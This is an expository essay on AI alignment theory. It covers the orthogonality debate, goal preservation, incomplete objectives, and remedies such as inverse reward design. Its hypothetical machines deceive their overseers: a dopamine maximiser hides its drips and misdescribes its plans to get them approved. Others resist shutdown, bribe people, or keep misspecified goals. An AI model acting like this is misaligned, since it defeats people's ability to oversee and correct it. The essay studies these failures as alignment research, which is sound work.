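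If this machine starts out badly mistaken, with *p* at 90%, it prefers the drip by 80 to 23. Then the builders hear of the plan and protest. They would be 95% likely to protest if they had meant a chosen life, but only 5% likely if they had meant dopamine. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers *p* to about 32%, and the machine now prefers ordinary help. A second machine, which ranks outcomes by dopamine alone, hears the same protest and draws the same conclusion about what the builders meant, but it still prefers the drip because its ranking doesn't depend on *p*.

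| What the machine does with "happiness" | Drip before the protest | Help before the protest | Drip after the protest | Help after the protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to work out what the builders meant | 80 | 23 | −36 | 40 |
| Ranks outcomes by dopamine | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

Loosemore's argument works against the first machine. If it ignored the protest, it would be making an error of belief, like the robot in *Get Smart*. It even has a reason to ask before anyone complains. If it knew for certain which meaning was right, it would choose the drip in nine cases out of ten and ordinary help in the tenth, for an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, whereas going ahead without asking is worth only 80.

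The second machine can agree with the programmers that they did not mean this, that they made a mistake when they wrote the code, and that they will be miserable until the needle goes in. None of this changes how much dopamine the drip produces, so the machine can reply "I don't care" without claiming to be infallible. It may conclude from the protest that people will resist, but that would only give it a reason to hide the drips.

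One of the first readers of Loosemore's longer version made much the same point. If programmers write code that maximises a quantity called B001, which they believe to be benevolence, the machine will pursue B001 even after it realises that people mean something else by "benevolence". Loosemore answered that he was using the word in its normal human sense, and that the gap between this sense and the code was the whole issue. But that gap is not a contradiction inside the machine. He also said elsewhere that by the doctrine he meant doing dumb things while realising that they are dumb, and a machine that does this does not falsely believe itself infallible.

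The gardener is like the first machine, except that its mistake is in planning rather than in reading the order. Its goal was to get strawberries to the kitchen, so it fails by its own standard when it burns them to charcoal, and Loosemore is right that something so inept could not outwit anybody. If its goal were instead to have no strawberries left on any plant by noon, the flamethrower would be a good tool and the kitchen's complaints would be irrelevant to that goal.

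Stories about genies have encouraged the confusion. A wish is a sentence, so listeners wonder why such a clever genie has misunderstood it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a "Golem Genie" that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". Loosemore reads this as the doctrine of infallibility under another name. But infallibility concerns how sure the machine is that it will succeed, and a genie could be unsure of every fact about the world while still being completely literal about what counts as success.

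*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) describes a similar misunderstanding of Bensinger's title. Some readers think the genie received the right objective and ignored it. In Barnett's reading, the genie cares too much about the objective it received and doesn't care about the intention behind it. The fault is then that the specification didn't match the intention. The CoinRun agent went wrong at a later step, because its reward was correct but it learned to pursue something else.

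### Writing "do what I mean" in code

Yudkowsky has doubts about the obvious remedy, which is to build the first machine and not the second. His doubts start from a mistake about programming that he thinks people make without noticing. In *Ghosts in the Machine* he recalls a man whose program printed its totals before calculating them. The man thought the computer should put the lines in the right order because that order was logical. Yudkowsky gives the answer he gave Hibbard, that the machine has no ghost to work out what the programmer wanted. If a machine is to interpret its orders charitably, its builders have to supply whatever does the interpreting.

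Loosemore agreed that there is no ghost but said that none is necessary, because another part of the program, the "checking code", could compare the machine's motives with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea" in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), but he warned that programmers can get this code wrong too. A machine that prefers to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might find that rewiring their brains achieves this best. Loosemore objected that a machine that has to check with the programmers before it acts should have asked them about the rewiring. He suspected that Yudkowsky had, without saying so, put efficiency above every other directive, and said that a designer could just as easily put it near the bottom.

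Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different designs. Yudkowsky's machine tries to increase satisfaction, and rewiring people increases it. Loosemore's machine can carry out a plan only if the programmers, as they are now, agree to it, and they would refuse a plan to rewire them. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's example, and it resembles Hibbard's proposal to judge the future by a person's earlier values.

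The gate is still code, so somebody has to define what counts as a plan, who the programmers are and what it means for them to agree. The gate also has to ensure that the machine describes its plans honestly, which is harder. If the machine still ranks outcomes by dopamine, the programmers' approval is an obstacle to it, and it has a reason to describe the drip as a promising treatment for low mood. The programmers cannot check every description in advance, because the machine would first have to describe each description to them.

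Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* distinguishes several levels of such understanding. At the lowest, a machine told to cure cancer might propose removing the tumour in a way that kills the patient, and people would have to veto the plan. A machine one level up knows that people care about health, so it proposes fewer such plans. At the next level, the machine also models what people expect to happen and reports where its own predictions differ from theirs, which is close to what an honest gate needs. Higher up, it can work out from people's writing why they want the cancer cured. At the top, it does what they would have asked for if they had been as smart as it is.

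Each step up has drawbacks. A more complicated goal is harder to train and more likely to break, and a machine with an accurate model of people is better able to deceive them if something else goes wrong. Arbital also warns that users may become complacent and stop checking a machine that is right 99% of the time.

Barnett points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, usually did what people intended and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He proposes that builders could ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the function that scores outcomes. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, but his proposal weakens Bensinger's argument about timing, which assumed that a machine able to explain human values would arrive too late to help. Builders can now consult a machine that understands a good deal about human values before they build one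 that could overpower them. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language this well so early.

The proposal supplies a better standard, but builders would still have to make another machine pursue it. They would also be relying on the model's ratings of outcomes unlike any that people have rated, and a strong optimiser might search for such outcomes. Even if a function rates ordinary lives as well as a sensible person would, it can still give a high score to some equivalent of the molecular smiley.

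### What a fixed standard leaves open to doubt

Some of Loosemore's argument applies to the machine that ranks outcomes by dopamine. Most of the failings he lists affect its beliefs and planning, so it has good reason to doubt both and to install sanity checks. It should check whether the drug might kill its patients or the supply might run out, but these checks would only make it better at running the drip.

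His argument is more promising when concepts are blurred. Suppose the machine's standard mentions "human pleasure", and the machine then learns enough neuroscience to grow a tray of nerve cells that release dopamine. The old standard may not settle whether the tray counts as a human, so the machine has to extend it. It could ask what its builders meant, or it could choose whichever extension is easiest to satisfy. Cleverness alone gives it no reason to prefer the builders' version.

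Engineers could give a machine a reason to doubt its goal. Yudkowsky himself sketches one way in *Ethical Injunctions*. A goal system could represent that it is incomplete and that programmers outside are still working on it. It could then keep a rule to shut itself down if it ever decides that fooling them is right, because such a decision probably indicates a malfunction. This machine would doubt its goal much as Loosemore wants. Later researchers have designed agents that treat a stated reward as evidence about what people want. But the doubt comes from the design, and a machine without it could be just as capable.

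For the same reason, Loosemore's most hopeful prediction doesn't follow. He expects that a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system, with the checking code in as secure a place as possible. A machine would have reason to repair anything that made its beliefs or plans worse. But the dopamine machine would judge the new design by its present standard, as Hibbard's agent judges its updates, and reject it because it would lead to fewer drips. MIRI, in a passage Barnett quotes, draws a comparison with people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex only for reproduction but don't then decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

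### Whether one incoherence spreads to the rest

Loosemore gives two reasons why a machine could not be irrational only about happiness. The first is that a reasoning system built on a massive contradiction will suffer from a "creeping irrationality" that spreads through its knowledge and causes it to fail. The argument rests on a standard proof in logic. If a system accepts a statement A, it must also accept "A or the moon is made of cheese". If it also accepts not-A, that rules out the first half, so it must conclude that the moon is made of cheese. It can prove any other statement in the same way.

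The proof needs two statements that contradict each other. "My conclusions are sometimes wrong" is consistent with "I will act on my best conclusion". A doctor who knows that she sometimes misdiagnoses people still has to prescribe something. "My builders wanted people to have lives they would choose" is also consistent with "I rank outcomes by dopamine", because one is about the builders and the other is about the machine. Even a true contradiction need not affect a system's reasoning about other subjects if the system keeps subjects apart. Loosemore accepts that people keep subjects apart, but he saw no reason to build a machine that does.

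Loosemore's other reason, about the machine's early development, is better. A planner that ignores overwhelming evidence about happiness will probably ignore overwhelming evidence about electricity too. He imagines a machine that intends to make its next move in a game of postal chess but takes the baby out to the compost heap instead. A reader accused him of simply defining superintelligence so that it could not make such mistakes. Loosemore replied that denying that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg does not depend on a definition, because a sea slug's mouth cannot bite through bone. He thinks a mind that cannot handle context similarly lacks the abilities it would need to defeat humanity.

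That inference is fair when the fault lies in machinery the system uses for everything, but it doesn't apply to a machine that is unusual only in the standard it judges by. The dopamine machine handles context well, and would use what it knows about people's fears and habits to keep them from stopping the drips.

An AI that aims to raise people's dopamine might also seem normal early on. While it has only a kitchen and a piano, its best way to raise anyone's dopamine is to cook good meals and play songs they like. As with the AI that cannot yet make smileys, its builders would see no bad behaviour to correct until it could make the drug. But before it learns to lie, they could ask it what it would do with a drug factory.

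## A Go player that never questions winning: two meanings of intelligence

The dopamine machine can know what people want, and even that its builders think it has gone badly wrong, but this knowledge need not give it any reason to rank outcomes differently. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon doubt that a mind could understand so much and never rethink its purpose. They use this doubt to question the logic of the usual argument that AI might wipe out humanity, which they think uses "intelligence" in two senses.

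Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument that AI poses an existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. If both are true, an AI that nobody can stop might have a goal that conflicts with human survival. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

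### General and instrumental intelligence

In the premise about control, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the human ability to deal with almost any subject. Müller and Cannon take this to include stepping back from a task and asking whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal without reflecting on the goal. In the choice rule, this means having an accurate P and maximising well while U stays fixed. If they are right, the argument fails because "intelligence" changes meaning partway through, as "light" does in the old example that feathers are light, what is light cannot be dark, and so feathers cannot be dark.

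They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If the orthogonality thesis refers to general intelligence, it becomes doubtful, because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of time, and a mind far better than ours should be able to do the same. If the premise about control refers to instrumental intelligence, then that premise becomes doubtful. A chess program can beat everyone alive without knowing that anything exists beyond the board. To threaten people, it would have to realise that it needs electricity and that its opponents have weaknesses away from the board.

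Müller and Cannon describe this as moving between frames, where a frame determines what is relevant to a problem. A foot soldier works out how to carry out his orders, while a commander may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an instrumental intelligence becomes dangerous only once it can change frames as the commander does. By then it is so general that anyone who claims it can't reflect on its goals has to explain why.

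### What the Go player can think

To illustrate the problem, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. Believers in the risk suppose that it can have four of them: that it can win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that its chances improve as it dominates the world, and that it should kill all humans because that would improve its chances further. They suppose that it cannot have the other ten, which include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why the program's realisations should stop just before it sees the relevance of reflecting on its goals, and write that the line "seems to be arbitrary".

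The line would be arbitrary if it divided thoughts by subject. A program that plans a bribe has to understand promises to predict whether its opponent will take the money and then lose as agreed. One forbidden thought is that stabbing a human hurts them and so should be avoided, but any program that plans to kill people already knows that stabbing hurts them. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Even a pure Go player has reason to agree, because inconsistent goals would make it waste effort undoing its own work.

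The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that "accessible" is ambiguous. It can mean that the program can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. All fourteen thoughts are accessible in the weaker sense, because a superintelligence can consider anything that we can. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

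He applies this to another thought on the forbidden list, that killing all humans has negative utility if everything else is equal. If "utility" means whatever the Go player ranks outcomes by, the thought is false, because the number of games won is held equal and killing everyone therefore has a utility of exactly zero. If "utility" means the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the player can accept the thought as true, but its ranking doesn't depend on that balance. On either reading, the player understands the thought and continues with its plan.

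*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) adds that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, meaning those an agent pursues for their own sake. It doesn't separate intelligence from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them.

The line can then be drawn on principle between considerations that change how many games the player expects to win and considerations that don't. The off switch matters to the player for this reason, and so do promises whenever a reputation for keeping them helps it win. Müller and Cannon's examples of changing frames fit this account. The general gives up the battle because she already wants to win the war. The adult who lets a child win at chess presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began. In both cases the wider frame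 includes a goal that the person already had, whereas the Go player has no goal beyond winning.

"General intelligence" therefore combines a broad understanding of the world with a willingness to change one's goals. Escaping human control requires that understanding, but Müller and Cannon have not shown that it also requires a willingness to change goals. Häggström goes further and regards all intelligence as instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal.

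### Judging a new goal by the old one

Müller and Cannon consider four things a defender might say about superintelligent agents: that they cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first, because a superintelligence by definition can do what people can, and the last, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards. He leaves open whether it would choose to reflect on its final goals, since this may depend on its design. He thinks it would rarely or never revise them, outside some special situations.

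His reason is that an agent needs a standard to compare goals. If a paperclip maximiser evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal, just as the dopamine machine would reject a redesign that led to fewer drips.

This depends on the agent scoring the future by its present goal. Suppose the Go player expects to play 1,000 more games. If it keeps its goal, it will win 900 of them, with the help of some bribery. If it adopts the goal of playing honestly, it will play honestly in 950 games but win only 600. It could also adopt a goal that counts every game as a success, and then stop trying to win.

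| Choice | Score by its present goal | Score by the goal it would then have |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal of winning | 900 | 900 |
| Adopt the goal of playing honestly | 600 | 950 |
| Adopt a goal that anything satisfies | 0 | 1,000 |

The player should keep trying to win if it judges by its present goal. A player that scored each choice by the goal it would have afterwards would change its goal, but it would choose a goal that any outcome satisfies over the goal of being honest. An agent can therefore be open to new goals without tending to choose better ones.

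Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied this formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their example, a chess agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They conclude that the power to rewrite itself is harmless, in the sense that the original goal survives, if and only if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and scores the future by its current utility function. For agents of this kind, they prove that every optimal policy essentially leaves the agent unmodified. Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), had established only that at least one such policy exists. Preserving the original goal is a problem if the designers chose the wrong one.

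In Häggström's special situations, an agent following the same rule would change its goal. He imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's code and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists other reasons for an agent to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its word so that others will trade with it, or drop part of a goal that takes too much storage and will hardly ever matter.

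*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) questions whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In the paper's example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall stays unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue. The paper argues that she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that she fails when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a means to it.

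Whether Marian makes a mistake depends on what she is maximising. Let Vₜ(s) be the value she gives to a state of the world *s* at time *t*. If she maximises the expected total of V₀(sₜ), which judges every later state by today's values, she has to press the button. If she maximises the expected total of Vₜ(sₜ), which judges each state by the values she has at the time, she doesn't have to. But an agent that maximises the second total would also want to give itself very easy goals immediately if it could. The choice rule uses the agent's U at the time of choosing, so by that rule Marian has made a mistake.

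People are the obvious counterexample, since they seem to give up even deeply held goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not likewise recognise that ecosystems are worthier. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason never had paperclips as its final goal, because its goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. By itself, this answer would let him reconcile any change of mind with his theory, but he later admitted that it was slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals like maximising paperclips are possible.

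Häggström thinks people change because they aren't clear about their final goals, if they have any. A trained network might be similar. The CoinRun agent had no single goal function to inspect, and a more capable system might have several conflicting drives. Häggström's mechanism explains why an agent with a definite final goal would usually keep it, but not why a very capable machine should have one.

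### If there are moral facts

Häggström's reply would fail if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral truths are objective, and if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover those truths and would be compelled to act on them once it knew them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, we should expect the paperclip maximiser to give up its goal. Häggström doubts that it holds, but he gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk without removing it.

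It might not save us even if it were true. If pleasure is objectively all that matters, an AI that acted on this might turn human bodies into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

The claim that moral knowledge compels action is also of limited use here. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards internalism, which ties sincere moral judgement to motivation. He argues that internalism is about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict what a machine will do. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, a strict internalist will conclude that its judgement was not sincere. Bostrom also allows for such a machine. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction,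 planning, and means-ends reasoning", and a mind might have this skill but lack a faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully. To rule out this machine, a critic would have to show that planning itself depends on having the right values.

### Whether intelligence comes with values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence does depend on values. No real mind can examine every course of action. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, and the world outside chess has no such limit. A mind therefore has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks its values determine what it ignores. For example, pain and bitter tastes evolved to steer animals away from injury and poison without the animals having to calculate the consequences. He concludes that in living things, knowledge and values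 evolved together and cannot be separated.

He thinks language models get their sense of relevance from human writing. They produce plausible continuations of a text, and what is plausible in human writing reflects the values of the people who wrote it. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it may explore new molecular techniques, but he sees zero probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

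Heylighen writes that the number of options is "physically uncomputable" for any realistically complex goal. That rules out a paperclip maximiser that examines every option, but an optimiser doesn't have to examine them all. Chess programs beat people without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they concentrate on moves that are likely to win. They need a way to pick out relevant moves, but those moves only have to be relevant to winning. Intelligence can thus depend on many values that differ from ours. By Heylighen's own account, natural selection gave animals selfishness and a drive for dominance along with their intelligence.

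He calls it "astronomically unlikely" that an AI forced by some company to maximise a single quantity could gain the power to exterminate humanity. This is a claim about probability, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist both in theory and as physical machines.

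Dung draws the same distinction in reply to Peter Railton, who suggests that sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together with sensitivity to evidence. If so, an amoral superintelligence would be unlikely but not impossible. Dung says that to refute the thesis, a critic has to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals. Reinforcement learning gives some evidence against such a link, because engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one that it collects by moving in circles. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

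Heylighen's argument has some force as a claim about what is likely. Training a model on human writing gives it detailed knowledge of human values, whether or not its developers intend this. But the same training lets the model continue a villain's speech as fluently as a saint's, so this knowledge alone doesn't determine what the model will pursue.

Heylighen also warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour those that spread best. They could then compete with us for electricity and evolve values that conflict with ours. Such agents would fit his account of intelligence, since they would use their values to judge what was relevant to spreading.

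## The variable left out of the objective

No objective that people write down mentions everything they care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed this problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of the same online conversation in which Pinker called goals extraneous to intelligence. Russell writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may find the outcome terrible if they care about one of those variables. King Midas had this problem when everything he touched turned to gold.

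In a longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell's main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions. He expects a capable system to protect itself and acquire resources because this helps it succeed at its task. None of this requires a false belief about the omitted variables or how much people care about them.

### When an omitted variable goes to an extreme

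Russell wrote that this happens "often", and whether it does depends on how the omitted variable is connected to the others. A chess program's objective leaves out the temperature of the next room, but no chess move changes that temperature. A dairy that counts only litres of milk will still feed its cows, because hungry cows give less milk, but it will feed them whatever produces the most milk, which may not be what is best for them. An omitted variable tends to end up at a bad value when it and the counted ones depend on the same scarce resource, such as money, land or time.

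Suppose a machine divides 12 units of a resource among three uses, a, b and c. Its owner values the result at ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit given to a use is worth less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as any use approaches zero. The specification leaves out c, so the machine maximises ln a + ln b. It gives a and b equal shares of whatever it doesn't allocate to c.

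| c | a and b, each | Specified score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

If the machine starts with 10 units in c, it first helps the owner by moving some of them to a and b. The true value to the owner peaks at the equal split. After that, every move that raises the specified score lowers the true value. The last step in the table raises the specified score by 0.17 and lowers the true value by 4.43. A weaker optimiser that stopped at c = 1 would have served the owner better.

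More information would not help the machine, just as it did not help the robot whose objective had no term for vases. Even a small weight on c would make a large difference. With the objective ln a + ln b + 0.1 ln c, the machine would leave about 0.57 units in c, and the true value would be 2.93.

An extreme value is not always harmful, either. If the owner valued the result at a + b + c, the machine could take everything from c and the total would still be 12. The harm in the example comes from diminishing returns, because the last units of c are worth a great deal to the owner but add very little value when moved to a or b.

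A more modest objective might seem to remove the temptation. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* imagines a system that makes widgets and could raise output from 10 to 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. With a target of 15 widgets, it could apparently just run an efficient factory. But suppose its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

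so it loses points for variability even when the average is exactly 15. A factory with a variance of 4 scores −4. If the system cuts the variance to 0.01 by taking control of its suppliers, it scores −0.01. That is a gain of only four points, but nothing else in the objective counts against it.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of Russell's remark. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective counts only J of them, where J is less than L, and rises as any of those J increases. The attributes compete because raising any of them uses some of a limited capacity. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot keeps changing the world until its score approaches the highest possible.

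If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little further, use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the objective counts, and score higher.

The main theorem gives the condition under which this is bad for the person. The condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states the person rates at *u* or better is compact. Loosely, this means that a drastic enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*. If the condition holds, full optimisation of any incomplete objective brings the person's utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, as long as the floor under an uncounted attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

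Diminishing returns usually satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per extra unit of capacity used on it. In the 12-unit example, the sensitivities are 1/a, 1/b and 1/c. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows. This assumes that utility and capacity are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that the capacity needed to raise an attribute by one unit never gets close to zero.

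Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they include, total value rises at first and later falls below its starting point.

Real systems will behave this way if the assumptions fit them, but several of the assumptions are open to doubt. One is that the objective gives uncounted attributes no weight. This suits a handwritten formula, but the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* describes how researchers moved from writing reward functions to learning them from human feedback. A learned reward might give some weight to nearly everything, and in the 12-unit example even a tenth of the correct weight prevented most of the damage. But if an attribute hardly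 varied in the feedback, its learned weight could be almost anything, including negative.

The floor might also be high enough to limit the owner's loss. If a law kept c from falling below 1, the owner in the example could not end up with less than 3.41, as long as the robot could not evade the law. The theorem describes where full optimisation ends, so it allows for a long period before then in which the robot does only good.

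Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also drop the assumption that the objective never changes. Updating the objective is not enough by itself, because a robot might destroy a large amount of an attribute the objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The best policy with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, taking from omitted attributes only what it can use. If the objective then includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the person is certain to benefit for a while and can change the objective before the benefit runs out.

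A stronger result holds if the robot also leaves uncounted attributes unchanged and the person always counts the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. Suppose the 12-unit machine starts from a = 9, b = 2 and c = 1. The owner first has it count a and c, and it makes each 5. The owner then has it count a and b, and it makes each 3.5. The true value rises from 2.89 to 3.91 and then to 4.11, close to the maximum of 4.16. For this to work, the owner has to monitor all three uses, react faster than the machine changes them, and keep the power to change its objective.

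### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Designers who cannot update the objective would have to get it right in advance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's preferences this would take. Their result covers objectives that judge only outcomes, whether designers write them or train them. The number of bits required is at least

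(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here *v* is the lowest value that counts as safe, and *q* is roughly the value people could expect if a very capable agent maximised an objective that had nothing to do with them. The highest probability, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring a particular outcome about if it tried is *p*. The part in square brackets is larger when a safe outcome is harder to single out. The factor 1/p is there because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to identify a long list of safe alternatives.

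How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If *v* is 0.5, *q* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, no larger than a photograph file. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the list might need to include millions or billions of outcomes.

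The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. In reality, someone who knows that people would hate to see one city poisoned can infer that they would hate to see another poisoned. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the value of one group gives no information about the value of another. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

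They also find, as in the 12-unit table, that limited optimisation can be useful. An agent that acts at random will rarely do much harm, since it would need some skill even to get a change to the software accepted. They prove that under fairly weak conditions, some imperfect objective, pursued with the right amount of restraint, gives better results than having no information.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale that distinguishes catastrophes from smaller losses. It has two reference points. One is how things would go if nobody deployed the agent. The other, usually far worse, is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. A broken vase moves us slightly from the first towards the second, while a catastrophe undoes much of what human activity has achieved.

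### Treating the reward as evidence

The best-known fix, proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), is for the agent to treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. Later the robot comes to lava, which Alice never thought about. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

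The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the environments she had in mind. If her true reward is r*, the probability that she writes down a reward r′ is proportional to exp(β × V). V is how well the robot scores on r* in the training environment when it pursues r′, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer what she may have wanted from what she wrote.

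There is no lava in training, so V is the same whether Alice hates lava, loves it or doesn't care. Her choice therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before. The robot does learn about grass, because Alice would probably have written something else if she had wanted it to drive on her lawn.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step. The short route takes 5 steps, 2 of them across lava, and the long route takes 9 steps on dirt. The robot treats −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely values for a square of lava, so the short route could score −25, −5 or +15.

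| How the robot treats lava | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the reward literally, with lava at 0 | −5 | −9 | Short |
| Averages over the three values | −5 | −9 | Short |
| Assumes the worst of the three values | −25 | −9 | Long |

Averaging gives lava a value of zero, as the literal reading does, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case.

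They tested this in simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had lava on 5% of their squares. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava substantially less often than one that took the reward literally. In the harder versions the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava, though less reliably when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to work out which weighting of the 50 numbers would match the behaviour her reward produced, and how uncertain to be about it.

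The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one of them identified as the target. The robot was uncertain which sensor Alice's reward was meant to follow, so it went to a target that both identified. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line faced a similar ambiguity between colour and shape, but nothing in its design made it cautious.

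Inverse reward design moves the omitted variable from the robot's utility function, U, into its beliefs about the world, P, so a robot that misjudges what Alice thinks of lava has a false belief. It also makes the robot uncertain about its own goal, as Loosemore demanded.

The protection works only if Alice was roughly right about everything that did appear in training. If c in the 12-unit example had varied widely while she tested the machine, and she still left it out, the machine would reasonably conclude that she didn't care about c. The robot must also consider the true reward, or something close to it, as a possibility. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the agent have a prior over possible rewards and a practical way to update it, but updating can't recover a reward whose prior probability is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that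 records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Perhaps no weighted sum of the three colours would match what Alice wants.

Assuming the worst also has a drawback, because the robot avoids a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, having seen neither before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

### Penalties for side effects

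A penalty for side effects is meant to protect omitted variables without requiring designers to work out what those variables are worth. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an ideal penalty would make the robot leave every uncounted attribute as it was, so any gain in a suitably chosen score would be a gain for the person. But designers would have to list those attributes, so most proposals restrict changes to the world more generally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one by Armstrong and Levinstein that penalises an agent according to how much the likely state of the world differs from what it would have been if the agent had never existed.

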